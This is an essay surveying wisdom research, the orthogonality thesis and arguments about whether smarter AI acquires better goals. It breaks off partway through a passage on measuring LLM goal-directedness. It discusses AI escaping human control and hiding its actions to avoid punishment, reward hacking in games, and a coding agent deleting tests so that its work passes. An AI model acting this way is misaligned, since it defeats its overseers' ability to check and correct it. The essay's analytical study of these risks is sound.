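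Aristotle's practical wisdom includes having the right ends, so a high score on a reasoning test does not show that someone has it. Psychologists have been trying to measure wisdom since about 1990. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) combines their results to see which other traits correlate with wisdom.

In the Berlin wisdom paradigm, researchers ask people to think aloud about a difficult situation, such as that of a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters then score the answers for knowledge about life and ways of dealing with its problems, attention to context, tolerance of other people's values, and recognition of uncertainty. Someone who asked about the girl's health, culture and situation at home would probably score higher than someone who just said she was too young.

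The psychologist Igor Grossmann asks participants how they think a conflict, such as a quarrel described in a letter to an advice column, will develop and why. Raters give participants credit for considering the perspectives of everyone involved, recognising that things may change and looking for a compromise.

Other researchers ask people to describe themselves in questionnaires. The answers can mislead because foolish people may not notice their own foolishness and wise people know their limits. Different measures of wisdom also agree only loosely, with correlations usually between 0.20 and 0.40, so they can't all be measuring the same thing well.

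The table gives the average correlations that Dong and colleagues found with intelligence and with agreeableness.

| Measure of wisdom | Correlation with intelligence | Correlation with agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Questionnaires | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| All tasks | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Berlin paradigm | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Grossmann's task | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Personality researchers usually consider a correlation of 0.10 small and one of 0.20 medium. With the overall correlation of 0.12, the cleverer of two people picked at random would also be the wiser about 54 times in 100. Even on the Berlin paradigm, this would happen only 57 times in 100, and intelligence accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in wisdom scores.

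The Berlin paradigm is the wisdom measure most closely related to intelligence, but people who do well on it are barely more agreeable than anyone else. *How to measure wisdom*, a comparison of several measures, found a correlation of -0.01 between Berlin scores and empathy. Clever people may do better on the task because they know more about life's problems and express that knowledge well. Dong and colleagues found that wisdom was more closely related to tests of vocabulary and acquired knowledge (0.21) than to tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems (0.07), which fits this explanation. Such knowledge doesn't require good character, since a con man could use it to choose his victims.

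The questionnaires are more closely related to agreeableness, but not noticeably related to intelligence. Part of their link with agreeableness may arise because people who describe themselves generously on one questionnaire do so on another. *Wisdom and value orientations* compared six measures of wisdom with what people said they valued. Only two of the six were associated with greater concern for the people close to them and for humanity in general.

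Wisdom might instead help people choose ends that are good for themselves. In *A route to well-being*, Grossmann and colleagues (2013) found that, in a random sample of Americans, those who reasoned more wisely about conflicts were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships and brooded less. But when Dong and colleagues combined the available studies, the correlation between scores on Grossmann's task and measures of happiness and satisfaction was -0.01, though the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between -0.16 and 0.14. So it is still unclear whether this kind of reasoning makes people happier.

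### Extrapolating from people to AI

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports that people systematically tend to infer moral qualities from a machine's intelligence, including the motivation to act morally.

Some participants in debates about AI risk defend a cautious version of this inference by pointing out that people with higher IQs tend to commit less crime and violence. They argue that if intelligence and goals are unrelated in AI systems, those who believe in a strong version of the orthogonality thesis should explain why people are an exception.

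A critic of this argument compared it to trusting an untested giant rocket. Large rockets like the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon, tend to blow up less often than the small ones that new companies build, but that doesn't mean a rocket a hundred times bigger than the Saturn V would be safe to launch without testing. The reply was that large rockets are safer because their explosions cost more, so engineers test them more thoroughly. Nobody tests clever people's brains more thoroughly than other people's, so the comparison doesn't explain the correlation in humans.

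That reply is fair, because the rocket comparison shows only that a correlation can fail in a new case if its cause is missing there. It doesn't identify the cause in people. But there are several plausible causes, and none gives much reason to trust a highly capable AI system.

Cleverer people may commit fewer crimes out of self-interest, since they usually have more to lose by going to prison and better lawful ways to get what they want. An AI system that could hide what it was doing, or that had no reason to fear punishment, would lack this motive for behaving well. If foresight about punishment explains most of the correlation in humans, the crime data are least reassuring about the AI systems most able to avoid being caught.

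Another possibility is that biology and upbringing affect both intelligence and behaviour. Lead poisoning in childhood, for example, lowers IQ and may make people more aggressive. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal populations, but one is polluted with lead. The average IQ is 103 in the clean neighbourhood and 93 in the polluted one, and 5 per cent of people in the first commit crimes compared with 15 per cent in the second. Even if IQ made no difference to crime within either neighbourhood, offenders overall would have an average IQ of 95.5 and everyone else would average about 98. Cleaning up the lead could raise IQ and reduce crime, but making an AI system more intelligent would not improve its behaviour in the same way.

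Intelligence may also make some people behave better because most people can feel sympathy and guilt, and most grow up among others who reward kindness. Someone who thinks carefully about a planned theft may picture the victim's distress and decide against it. An agent without sympathy could picture the same distress just as accurately and see no reason to stop. Comparing clever people with less clever people can't show what intelligence would do without these feelings, since almost everyone has them. Whether an AI system has anything that plays the same role depends on how its developers train it.

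A critic who claims that intelligence has no connection with how people behave is also mistaken. Human data are relevant to the no-correlation reading because it is about agents that actually arise, including people. That reading looks roughly right for Machiavellianism and narcissism, but the lower test scores of offenders count against it if we treat criminal behaviour as a sign of someone's goals.

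But even a straight-line extrapolation would give little reassurance. An agent with an IQ of 250 would be ten standard deviations above the human average, far beyond anything the tests can measure. If the correlation of -0.075 between intelligence and psychopathy extended that far, we would predict that the agent was 0.75 standard deviations less psychopathic than the average person. It would still be more psychopathic than about 23 per cent of people, and far better than any of them at achieving its goals.

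## Arguments that greater intelligence brings better ends

We can infer little from correlations among people about machines far more capable than any person. Some philosophers and AI researchers have therefore tried to show by argument that greater intelligence brings better ends, either because of what morality and intelligence are or because of how intelligent agents come to exist. They mostly discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Some of their arguments, if sound, would refute the possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis. Others concern which agents are likely to arise, so they could refute only the no-correlation reading.

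### Moral truths and the motive to act on them

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines an argument that the mathematician Olle Häggström set out in 2018:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who knows that an act is morally right is motivated to do it.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

If this is sound, nobody could build a superintelligence that knew what was right and had no interest in doing it.

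Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the subject accepted or leaned towards it. The specialists were divided on moral internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate whoever makes them, with 41 per cent for and 45 per cent against. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

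Defenders of the argument compare moral truths with mathematical ones. A machine clever enough to outwit humanity would have to know calculus, which it can't learn just by looking at the world. If general reasoning is enough to discover mathematical truths, they say, it should be enough to discover moral truths too. But a false moral view need not lead to contradictions, as mistakes in mathematics do. An agent that starts out convinced that only pleasure matters and one that starts out convinced that only paperclips do could each spend a century making their views more coherent without getting any closer to agreement.

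The same difficulty arises with Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He knows that an operation on Tuesday would hurt as much as one on Wednesday, so he has no false belief for greater intelligence to correct. Defenders say that a good enough thinker would see that the day of the week is irrelevant. But even if the man is irrational, we need some reason to think that greater skill at planning would make him care about pain on Tuesdays.

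Dung grants that a superintelligence would know the moral truths, and accepts a strong form of internalism for the sake of argument, but still rejects the conclusion. Consider what philosophers call an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives excellent advice, but feels no inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Internalists don't usually deny that she could exist, only that she sincerely judges that she ought to do these things, perhaps because she uses "ought" just to report what other people call right. So internalism affects how we describe her, but doesn't predict what would happen if she became more intelligent. Similarly, a superintelligence could announce that killing is wrong and then turn everybody into paperclips, and internalism would imply only that the announcement was not a genuine moral judgement.

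The argument looks stronger than it is because "know" can mean two things. A superintelligence might know moral truths as the professor does, by being able to state and apply them. If moral truths exist, it probably would know them in this sense, but we have no reason to think this would motivate it. Knowing a moral truth might instead include being moved by it. Moral knowledge would then motivate by definition, but nobody has shown that a superintelligence would have this kind of knowledge.

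Many internalists also hold a view that is too weak to support the argument. They think that moral judgements give some motivation to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh it. A superintelligence might be neither normal nor rational in the relevant sense. Even if it were, a slight reluctance to kill would not stop an agent that had a much stronger desire to make paperclips.

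A defender could argue that moral truths would motivate any mind that understood them. Arbital calls this "universalist moral internalism" and says that few modern philosophers mean anything so strong. Suppose an AI predicts what people will say about morality as accurately as any philosopher, and builds whatever it needs to make paperclips. Even if it doesn't truly understand morality, that doesn't limit what it can do. To rule out such an agent, the defender would have to show that indifference to morality makes an agent less capable.

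### Why an agent might not question its goal

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it odd that an AI could master human moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never use it to question its own pursuit of paperclips. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

The usual answer is that an agent can question its goal without having a motive to change it. Arbital compares this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse because he doesn't want people killed and can foresee what he would do after taking it. An agent that wanted only paperclips would likewise refuse a pill that made it kind, since a kinder agent would make fewer paperclips.

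But people do revise their final ends, so this can't be true of every mind. The more plausible of Dung's two suggestions is that intelligence and goals may be linked in people but separate in AI systems, because developers can determine what a system pursues by a process that doesn't depend on its reasoning. People's goals are also often vague and in conflict, so someone reconsidering his life may have no settled standard by which a change would count as a loss. Dung's other suggestion is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is unconvincing, because hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, and because hardly anything people live for would then count as a final goal.

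An agent may have reason to give up even a precise goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) offers environment-dependent counterexamples to the thesis. One can imagine a powerful rival threatening to destroy every paperclip unless the agent stops wanting them. Such cases refute the strong claim that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, but not the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment. They also give no reason to expect better ends, since the rival could demand that the agent adopt a worse goal.

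A commenter on Armstrong's paper suggested another way intelligent agents might come to agree. Perhaps an agent can't improve itself beyond some point without a talent for philosophy, and perhaps that talent leads every agent to the same goal. Armstrong answered that we don't know enough to call this likely. The commenter replied that we don't know enough to call it very unlikely either, which seems fair. But the shared goal might not be good for us. The commenter imagined a philosopher who decides that every goal is arbitrary except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain. An AI that reached that conclusion might replace people with something that could experience pleasure more efficiently.

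Some defenders point out that even clever psychopaths care about their own suffering, and infer that intelligence at least leads agents to ends that are good for themselves. But less clever psychopaths also care about their own suffering, so this is weak evidence that intelligence is responsible. To reach morally good ends, defenders add Parfit's argument that the distinction between oneself and others is arbitrary. An agent could understand that argument and remain selfish, just as the professor of ethics understood her own lectures but didn't act on them.

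### One word for two abilities

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who use the orthogonality thesis to show that AI threatens humanity's survival rely on two different notions of intelligence. Cannon describes the argument they are criticising in a post called *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* It goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is possible and would be out of human control.
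2. More or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal.
3. Therefore, there could be a superintelligence out of human control whose goals conflict with our survival.

Müller and Cannon's objection also has a few steps:

1. The claim that AI would escape human control requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back and reconsider how one has framed a problem.
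2. The claim that any goal is possible requires instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at reaching a given goal.
3. An argument fails if its premises use the same word for different things.
4. Therefore, the argument for existential risk fails.

They add that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout would not save the argument, because at least one premise would be false. If "intelligence" means skill at reaching a given goal, they doubt that even a great deal of it would put AI out of our control. If it means general intelligence, a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, so it could not have just any goal.

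The best reply is to use the instrumental notion of intelligence throughout and deny that it is too weak. Reaching a goal often involves reframing the problem. For example, an engineer who can't build a strong enough bridge may propose a tunnel without asking whether anyone needs to cross the river. An AI that reframed problems well enough could find ways around our attempts to control it without having to doubt its final goal. It might also be able to ask whether the goal was worthwhile, but the case of Gandhi's pill suggests that this ability would not in itself give it a reason to change the goal.

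The objection is right about a real risk of confusion. A chess program is superb at reaching one goal but has no means of escaping anybody's control, so evidence that machines are good at set tasks is not evidence that we will lose control of them. Müller and Cannon still accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

The risk argument also has a gap that doesn't depend on the meaning of "intelligence". It concludes that a superintelligence could have goals that conflict with our survival, but it doesn't establish how likely this is. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes the orthogonality thesis to mean that training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals. He adds a separate premise that giving AI the right goals is hard, or at least that it is hard to be confident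 of success before deploying the system. Tarsney isn't sure that this premise is true, and the orthogonality thesis can't establish it.

### Whether wisdom is just more intelligence

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, discusses the view that a sufficiently intelligent system would also be wise. He calls this the intelligence-completeness thesis and rejects it. The case for it goes like this:

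1. Agents often fail at their own goals because they ignore the distant future, other people's interests or losses they can't undo.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would see this and take account of all three.
3. Wisdom consists in taking account of all three.
4. Therefore, a sufficiently intelligent agent would be wise.

Chang accepts that more intelligent systems are, on average, better at considering long time spans and affected parties. But he argues that intelligence is skill at pursuing a given goal, and that deciding whether anyone should pursue the goal at all takes wisdom. As long as the goal stays fixed, getting better at pursuing it gives an agent no reason to reject it. This is his best argument, and it reveals the flaw in the case that greater intelligence brings better ends. An agent can consider other people's interests solely because those people might help or obstruct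 it, as a swindler does when he studies what his victims want.

Chang's other arguments are weaker. He appeals to the orthogonality thesis, but someone who thinks that intelligence brings wisdom already rejects that thesis, so he assumes what he has to prove. He also describes a patient who silences back pain with pills while an injury gets worse, and a programming agent that is told to clean up a project and deletes the tests that would have revealed its faults. Both seem to show too little intelligence. The patient presumably wants to be healthy, and a better planner with that goal would have the injury examined. If the programming agent was trying to do what its user wanted, a more intelligent one would have kept the tests. Chang also notes that flattery and invented facts have persisted through several generations of increasingly capable language models. This is evidence that such failures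 don't disappear quickly, but his opponents can reply that none of these models was intelligent enough.

Philosophers have long hoped to show that everyone has reason to be decent, whatever their goals. Sharadin gives several examples in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. On a common interpretation of Kant, people with limited powers will sometimes need help to achieve their goals, so they have reason to want a world where people help each other. Christine Korsgaard argues that all rational agents have reason to value their own capacity to have goals, and tries to derive a commitment to morality from this.

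The argument about mutual help gets weaker as an agent gets stronger. A person who might fall ill has reason to keep on good terms with the neighbours, but an agent that could do everything for itself would have no such reason. The students who cooperated less when their games were likely to end sooner were responding to a similar change in incentives. Korsgaard's argument doesn't depend on the agent being weak, but it is controversial, and an agent could value its own capacity to have goals without valuing anybody else's.

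*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* makes a more modest proposal. It accepts that Hume's separation of facts from values is a strong reason to think any final goal is possible, but doubts that this separation tells us much about how an agent would pursue one. An AI that wanted paperclips might still find it useful to keep its promises to suppliers, and we would have reason to welcome this, but only while the AI needed them.

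### Values that develop along with knowledge

Other arguments concern how intelligent agents come to exist. They assume that whatever makes agents intelligent also shapes their ends. If so, an agent's intelligence could be evidence about its ends, even though exceptions are possible.

The philosopher Peter Railton, whose 2020 essay Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, and he cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths. On this view, a very intelligent system would probably, though not necessarily, acquire moral responses as it learned. Dung answers again that moral understanding is not moral motivation. This answer is less convincing here, because Dung imagines a system that already has paperclips as its only final goal, while Railton asks which goals a system would acquire. The human data are a greater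 problem for Railton. If the two kinds of learning were closely connected, we would expect psychopathy to be much more strongly related to low intelligence than it is.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that values are part of what makes intelligence possible:

1. In a complicated world, no agent can examine every possible course of action.
2. An intelligent agent therefore needs values to tell it which possibilities deserve attention.
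3. Living things and language models acquire these values together with their knowledge.
4. Therefore, their intelligence is not independent of their values.

A game of chess with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns allows roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Animals cope with a far more complicated world because evolution has given them shortcuts. Disgust at a bitter berry, for example, is both a value and a prediction that the berry may be poisonous. Large language models learn to predict the next piece of text from vast amounts of human writing, and they pick up people's shortcuts from it. Heylighen thinks that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing it has learned makes this a plausible next step.

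An intelligent agent needs some way of ignoring what is irrelevant, but what counts as relevant depends on its goal. A miner and a botanist on the same hillside notice different things, and neither is paralysed by the number of things to notice. Heylighen makes the stronger claim that an agent with a single overriding goal would have too many possibilities to consider. Chess programs are a counterexample, at least within chess, because their only goal is to win and they beat every human player without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. The real world is much less orderly than chess, as Heylighen could reply, but someone trying to save as many lives as possible faces the same disorder as someone trying to make as many paperclips as possible, so this gives no reason to think that only humane goals are manageable.

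Heylighen's point about language models is more persuasive. A system that learns from human writing will probably treat murder as abnormal and kindness as normal, which is evidence against the no-correlation reading for systems of this kind. But people also write about conquest and fraud, and Crassus's wish for a triumph was a human one. Heylighen also says that language models get their goals from their users, who may be terrorists or criminals. Unless developers train a model to refuse, it can use the same skill to help a hospital or a blackmailer.

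### Goals that survive competition

The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant agent devoted to paperclips could exist, but argues that it would probably not last:

1. Highly capable agents will improve themselves and compete with each other.
2. An agent with a narrow goal must keep reinterpreting the goal as its understanding of the world changes, and must resist improvements that would alter it.
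3. An agent that values intelligence for its own sake avoids these costs.
4. Therefore, the agents that survive will tend to value intelligence for its own sake.

The essay claims only that competition would favour agents that want to become more intelligent. It does not argue that their ends would be morally better, and it explicitly denies that intelligent agents would be friendly to people.

An agent that wanted paperclips would also have reason to become more intelligent, because intelligence is useful for making them. The essay replies that preserving its narrow goal would still put it at a disadvantage. How much this matters depends on the size of the disadvantage. Suppose one agent doubles its resources every year and its rival's resources grow by 99.9 per cent. After a century, the faster one is only about 5 per cent richer. If the rival's resources grow by 90 per cent instead, the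 faster one ends up about 170 times richer. The essay doesn't estimate the disadvantage, so we can't tell which case is more realistic.

A narrow agent might also defeat all its rivals before competition could eliminate it. The essay treats this as the strongest objection, and answers that such an agent would still need great intelligence to guard against new threats. That need gives the agent a reason to use intelligence, but not to value it as a final end. Competition also doesn't always reward intelligence, since ants have done very well without much of it.

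The essay gives two examples of evidence that would count against it. The first is more capable AI models keeping exactly the goals that their training rewarded, even as their understanding of the world changed. The second is narrow agents regularly beating agents that pursued intelligence in complex environments.

*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* goes much further, claiming that every agent's only real goal is to exist in a competitive world. In this view, an apple tree's genes use juicy apples to get people to look after the tree. But this confuses what natural selection favours with what an agent wants. People use contraception and join celibate religious orders, although natural selection favours those who leave descendants.

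### The cost of being able to pursue anything

*Orthogonality is expensive* gives a practical reason to expect skills and goals to go together:

1. An agent that could switch to any goal at any time would need to keep information useful for every possible goal.
2. Gathering and using all this information takes a great deal of computing power.
3. Developers can save computing power by building agents whose skills suit particular goals.
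4. Therefore, the agents they build will usually not be equally good at every goal.

Some AI systems have separate components that predict what will happen, score the outcomes and choose a plan. Developers can give such a system a new goal by replacing the component that scores outcomes. But planning everything afresh is slow, so many systems instead learn directly which actions earn rewards. What they learn may be useless if the goal changes.

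This counts against the idea that one agent can swap its goals freely without losing any skill. It does not count against the possibility reading, the claim that developers could build an agent for any goal, which *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes from the first idea. An agent that specialised in paperclips would save as much computing power as one that specialised in nursing. The argument supports a link between the goals developers train for and the skills that agents acquire, but the link could be unwelcome. One commenter expected agents trained to chat to be easy to align with friendly conversation, and agents trained to win long strategic games to be easy to align with seeking power.

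Jessica Taylor takes a middle position in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She doubts that agents divide neatly into beliefs, which change as they learn, and values, which don't. Learning more may change some of an agent's values and not others. A child who loves a magician because she thinks his magic is real will lose that reason when she learns how the tricks work, but a child who simply likes watching him can go on enjoying the show. If some values depend on beliefs in this way, intelligence and goals are unlikely to be completely independent in most agents, but the values that change could get better or worse.

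### The case that almost any goal is possible

Arbital's main argument for the orthogonality thesis starts with aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make:

1. If aliens paid us enough, we could work out how to make a great many paperclips.
2. To do so, we would need to answer factual questions, such as how many paperclips a given plan would produce.
3. The answers to those questions don't depend on why anyone wants paperclips.
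4. Therefore, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be as good at making them as we would be.

Arbital concludes from this that if people could achieve something for pay, an agent could in principle be at least as good at achieving it for its own sake. The argument excludes only goals that nobody could pursue effectively for any reason, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Moral motivation would be an exception only if agents without it were bad at answering factual questions.

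One might object that similar reasoning would show that an agent could be brilliant while believing that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital accepts that some arguments for orthogonality have this problem, such as the argument that the range of possible minds is so vast that it must contain nearly everything. But the argument about paid work does not have this problem, because false beliefs make plans fail. An agent with that belief that bought two crates of wire and then two more would expect to have five and would run short. Wanting paperclips would not by itself cause such a mistake.

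Armstrong argues that anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis must believe there is some goal that no highly intelligent agent could have. People could try for a million years, with vast resources and excellent knowledge of AI, to build an intelligent agent with that goal, and they would have to fail. Armstrong finds this hard to believe, and quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. He finds it especially hard to believe that all superintelligences would end up with the same few goals. Designers with immoral aims would then be unable to build a superintelligence that shared them, even if they knew its goals might diverge from theirs and did everything they could to prevent that.

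He also describes a way to build an agent with almost any goal. Suppose we connected an oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions, and does so accurately, to a much less intelligent AI that wanted, say, paperclips. The lesser AI would propose plans, ask the oracle what each would lead to, and carry out the one that produced the most paperclips. Together they would make a highly competent agent with a silly goal. The example assumes that a superintelligence would answer honestly without pursuing aims of its own. Someone who thinks all superintelligences develop moral aims might expect the oracle to refuse or lie.

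Armstrong's case also relied on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent with unlimited computing power, which he said would work with any goal. He accepted a commenter's correction that AIXI can pursue only a reward signal it receives through its senses, not a goal such as filling the world with diamonds. Arbital also notes this limitation. The thesis needs only one suitable design for each goal, but that is harder to show without AIXI as a universal example.

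Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, told Arbital's contributors that 99 per cent confidence in the orthogonality thesis was far too high if the thesis meant that an agent with any goal could be as efficient as any other. He suggested that some goals might not remain stable in a powerful AI that modified itself. For instance, developers might only be able to give an AI lasting goals about its own sensory data, because those are easiest to check during training. If the thesis failed in this way, the impossible goals might be the humane ones, so refuting it would not necessarily be good news.

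### Whether these arguments rule out a correlation

The case for the orthogonality thesis is strong if the thesis claims only that a highly intelligent agent could have any goal, but it shows little about whether more intelligent agents tend to have better goals. Developers might be able to build a highly intelligent agent with any goal, as Armstrong and Arbital claim, and still give nearly all such agents the goal of helping people.

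*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes this criticism of both Armstrong and Bostrom. Armstrong argues mainly against the extreme view that all superintelligences must have one of a few goals, so even if he is right, intelligence and goals could still be strongly correlated. The paper also gives reasons to expect a correlation. Software engineers overwhelmingly don't want to destroy the world, for instance, so they will try to build AI whose goals are compatible with ours. The remaining question is how often they will succeed, which we can't answer by imagining possible minds.

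Readers seem to confuse the two claims. In an informal poll in the same essay, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. The samples are tiny, and the author suspects that the wording and an early comment influenced the answers, but the results at least show that people who know the term can understand it in very different ways.

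Armstrong's own paper supports a cautious interpretation. He describes a "Bayesian" version of the thesis, which concerns what we can rule out given current knowledge. On this version, we should take a wide range of goals seriously as long as we know little about how people will build superintelligence, and the range should narrow as we learn more about the methods and the designers' aims. He expects this version to have "pretty much collapsed" by the time people are about to build the first such systems, because particular goals or mistakes will by then be the most likely outcome.

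Dung tries to relate the argument more closely to existing AI systems. Developers often train AI by reinforcement learning, in which a formula called a reward function scores what the system does. They can choose almost any reward function, and systems often become very good at earning rewards even when the function is silly. Some video-game systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. So training that makes a system skilful doesn't by itself give it sensible goals.

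This is good evidence about narrow skills, but Dung admits that it may not extend to superintelligence. Rewards that come too rarely teach a system very little, and perhaps only some reward functions can produce the ability to solve a wide range of difficult real-world problems. He thinks that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent needs certain final goals to have or acquire certain abilities. If great scientific ability required curiosity, for example, every great artificial scientist would be curious, but it could still be cruel unless learning science also required kindness.

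## Measuring how fully an AI agent pursues a goal

Arguments about paperclip maximizers usually assume an agent that uses all its ability to pursue its goal. Existing AI agents often don't. A language model that has to find the tallest of several blocks with an inaccurate ruler may measure each block once and guess, even though it measures a block several times when measuring is its only task. Someone who saw only a wrong answer couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or hadn't used it.

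Task success depends on both ability and effort. Two pupils might each score 60 per cent in an exam, one by working at the limit of her ability and the other by leaving halfway through. To tell them apart, a teacher needs separate evidence of what each can do. AI researchers need the same kind of evidence to measure goal-directedness, which is how fully an agent uses its abilities towards a given goal. "Effort" here means only the share of its ability that an agent uses, and does not imply that the agent has feelings.

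### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness (GD) as a fraction:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return the agent's abilities allow − random return)

The return is the agent's average score on a task, and the random return is its average score if it chose actions at random. An agent that makes full use of its abilities has a GD of 1, one that performs at chance has a GD of 0, and one that does worse than chance has a negative GD. A GD above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the agent's abilities.

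Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and that pairs picked at random average 15.0 cm.

| Agent | Random choice | Best its abilities allow | Actual tower | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More able | 15.0 cm | 18.0 cm | 17.1 cm | 0.70 |
| Less able | 15.0 cm | 16.5 cm | 16.4 cm | 0.93 |

The more able agent improves on random choice by 2.1 cm out of a possible 3.0 cm, and the less able one by 1.4 cm out of a possible 1.5 cm. So the more able agent builds the taller tower but uses a smaller share of its ability.

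The accuracy of these scores depends on the estimates of the agents' abilities, and weak agents' scores are especially sensitive to errors in those estimates. If both agents could have built towers 0.2 cm taller than the researchers thought, the less able agent's GD would fall from 0.93 to 0.82, and the more able agent's from 0.70 to 0.66. If an agent's abilities allow nothing better than random choice, the denominator is zero and GD is undefined.

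### Building towers from blocks

To estimate ability, Everitt and colleagues used tasks they could split into smaller ones. Their simulated world contains three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. An agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height, so repeated readings help. If two blocks are 9.0 and 8.5 cm tall, an agent that measures each once will get their order wrong about a third of the time. Nine readings of each would reduce that to about 11 per cent.

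In the information-gathering task, the agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The researchers recorded its errors in a separate task where it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured blocks equally well during the tower task.

For example, suppose blocks A, B and C are really 9.0, 8.5 and 8.0 cm tall. The simulation draws an error for each block from the agent's record, say −0.8, +0.2 and +0.4 cm, which makes the estimates 8.2, 8.7 and 8.4 cm. An agent with these estimates would stack B and C. The simulation records their true combined height, 16.5 cm, although A and B would have made a tower of 17.5 cm. The average of 10,000 such runs is the best return that the agent's abilities allow. An agent that is bad at measuring can therefore have a GD of 1 without always building the tallest tower.

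Another task tests thinking: the agent knows the blocks' heights and has to divide the blocks between two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. The researchers separately tested how many arrangements the agent could think of, how accurately it worked out their heights, and whether it could pick the best from a list. In a third task, the agent also has to build the towers, while the simulation replaces about one action in five with a random one and sometimes interrupts with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of these demands and hides the blocks' heights again.

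### Agents that stop measuring too soon

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring.

Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and went ahead without them. Its towers were worse than they could have been. The instructions set no limit on measurements, so taking fewer did not help it meet the stated goal.

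GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building an arrangement chosen for it, but no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Language models often do worse in long conversations, which might have explained shortfalls like this. To check, the researchers gave the Gemini models the small tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the whole task, so length can't be the full explanation.

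The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This order also roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, except among the Gemini models. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model, but all of the tests involved blocks, so the results might not predict how a model would handle a different kind of task, such as preparing a tax return.

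The method assumes that models use their full ability on the small tasks. If the more able agent in the example had already been cutting corners there, the simulation might have put its best tower at 17.3 cm instead of 18.0, which would have raised its GD from 0.70 to 0.91. A model that holds back effort on every task can therefore get a high GD. The method can also give a low GD to a model that is making a full effort, if it can do every step but can't work out how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that models nearly always had the right approach, though some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

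Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers only a little, and they stayed well below what its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in five models across a wide range of tasks. Telling a model that a task was meaningless or futile reliably reduced the quality and length of its answers, while promises of money or threats of punishment had mixed effects. But telling a model there is no point in trying hard is close to telling it not to, so a model that then writes a short, careless answer may be doing what it thinks the user wants.

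Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because these often invented the simulated world's replies instead of waiting for them. Newer agents still have trouble persisting with long tasks. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked two programming agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, to collect a set number of distinct, valid items from software projects. The agents completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but only three of the nine in each condition that required 100. The drop could occur even if the agents did not slacken as the work went on. An agent with a constant 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each item would finish 50 items about 61 per cent of the time and 100 items about 37 per cent.

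### Predicting a mouse from its love of cheese

An older measure, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), does not require an estimate of the agent's ability. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in crediting a system with goals if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. They measure how much better we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming it has a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness, because their predictions assume the agent's behaviour is as random as possible given how well it achieves the goal.

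Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has three steps:

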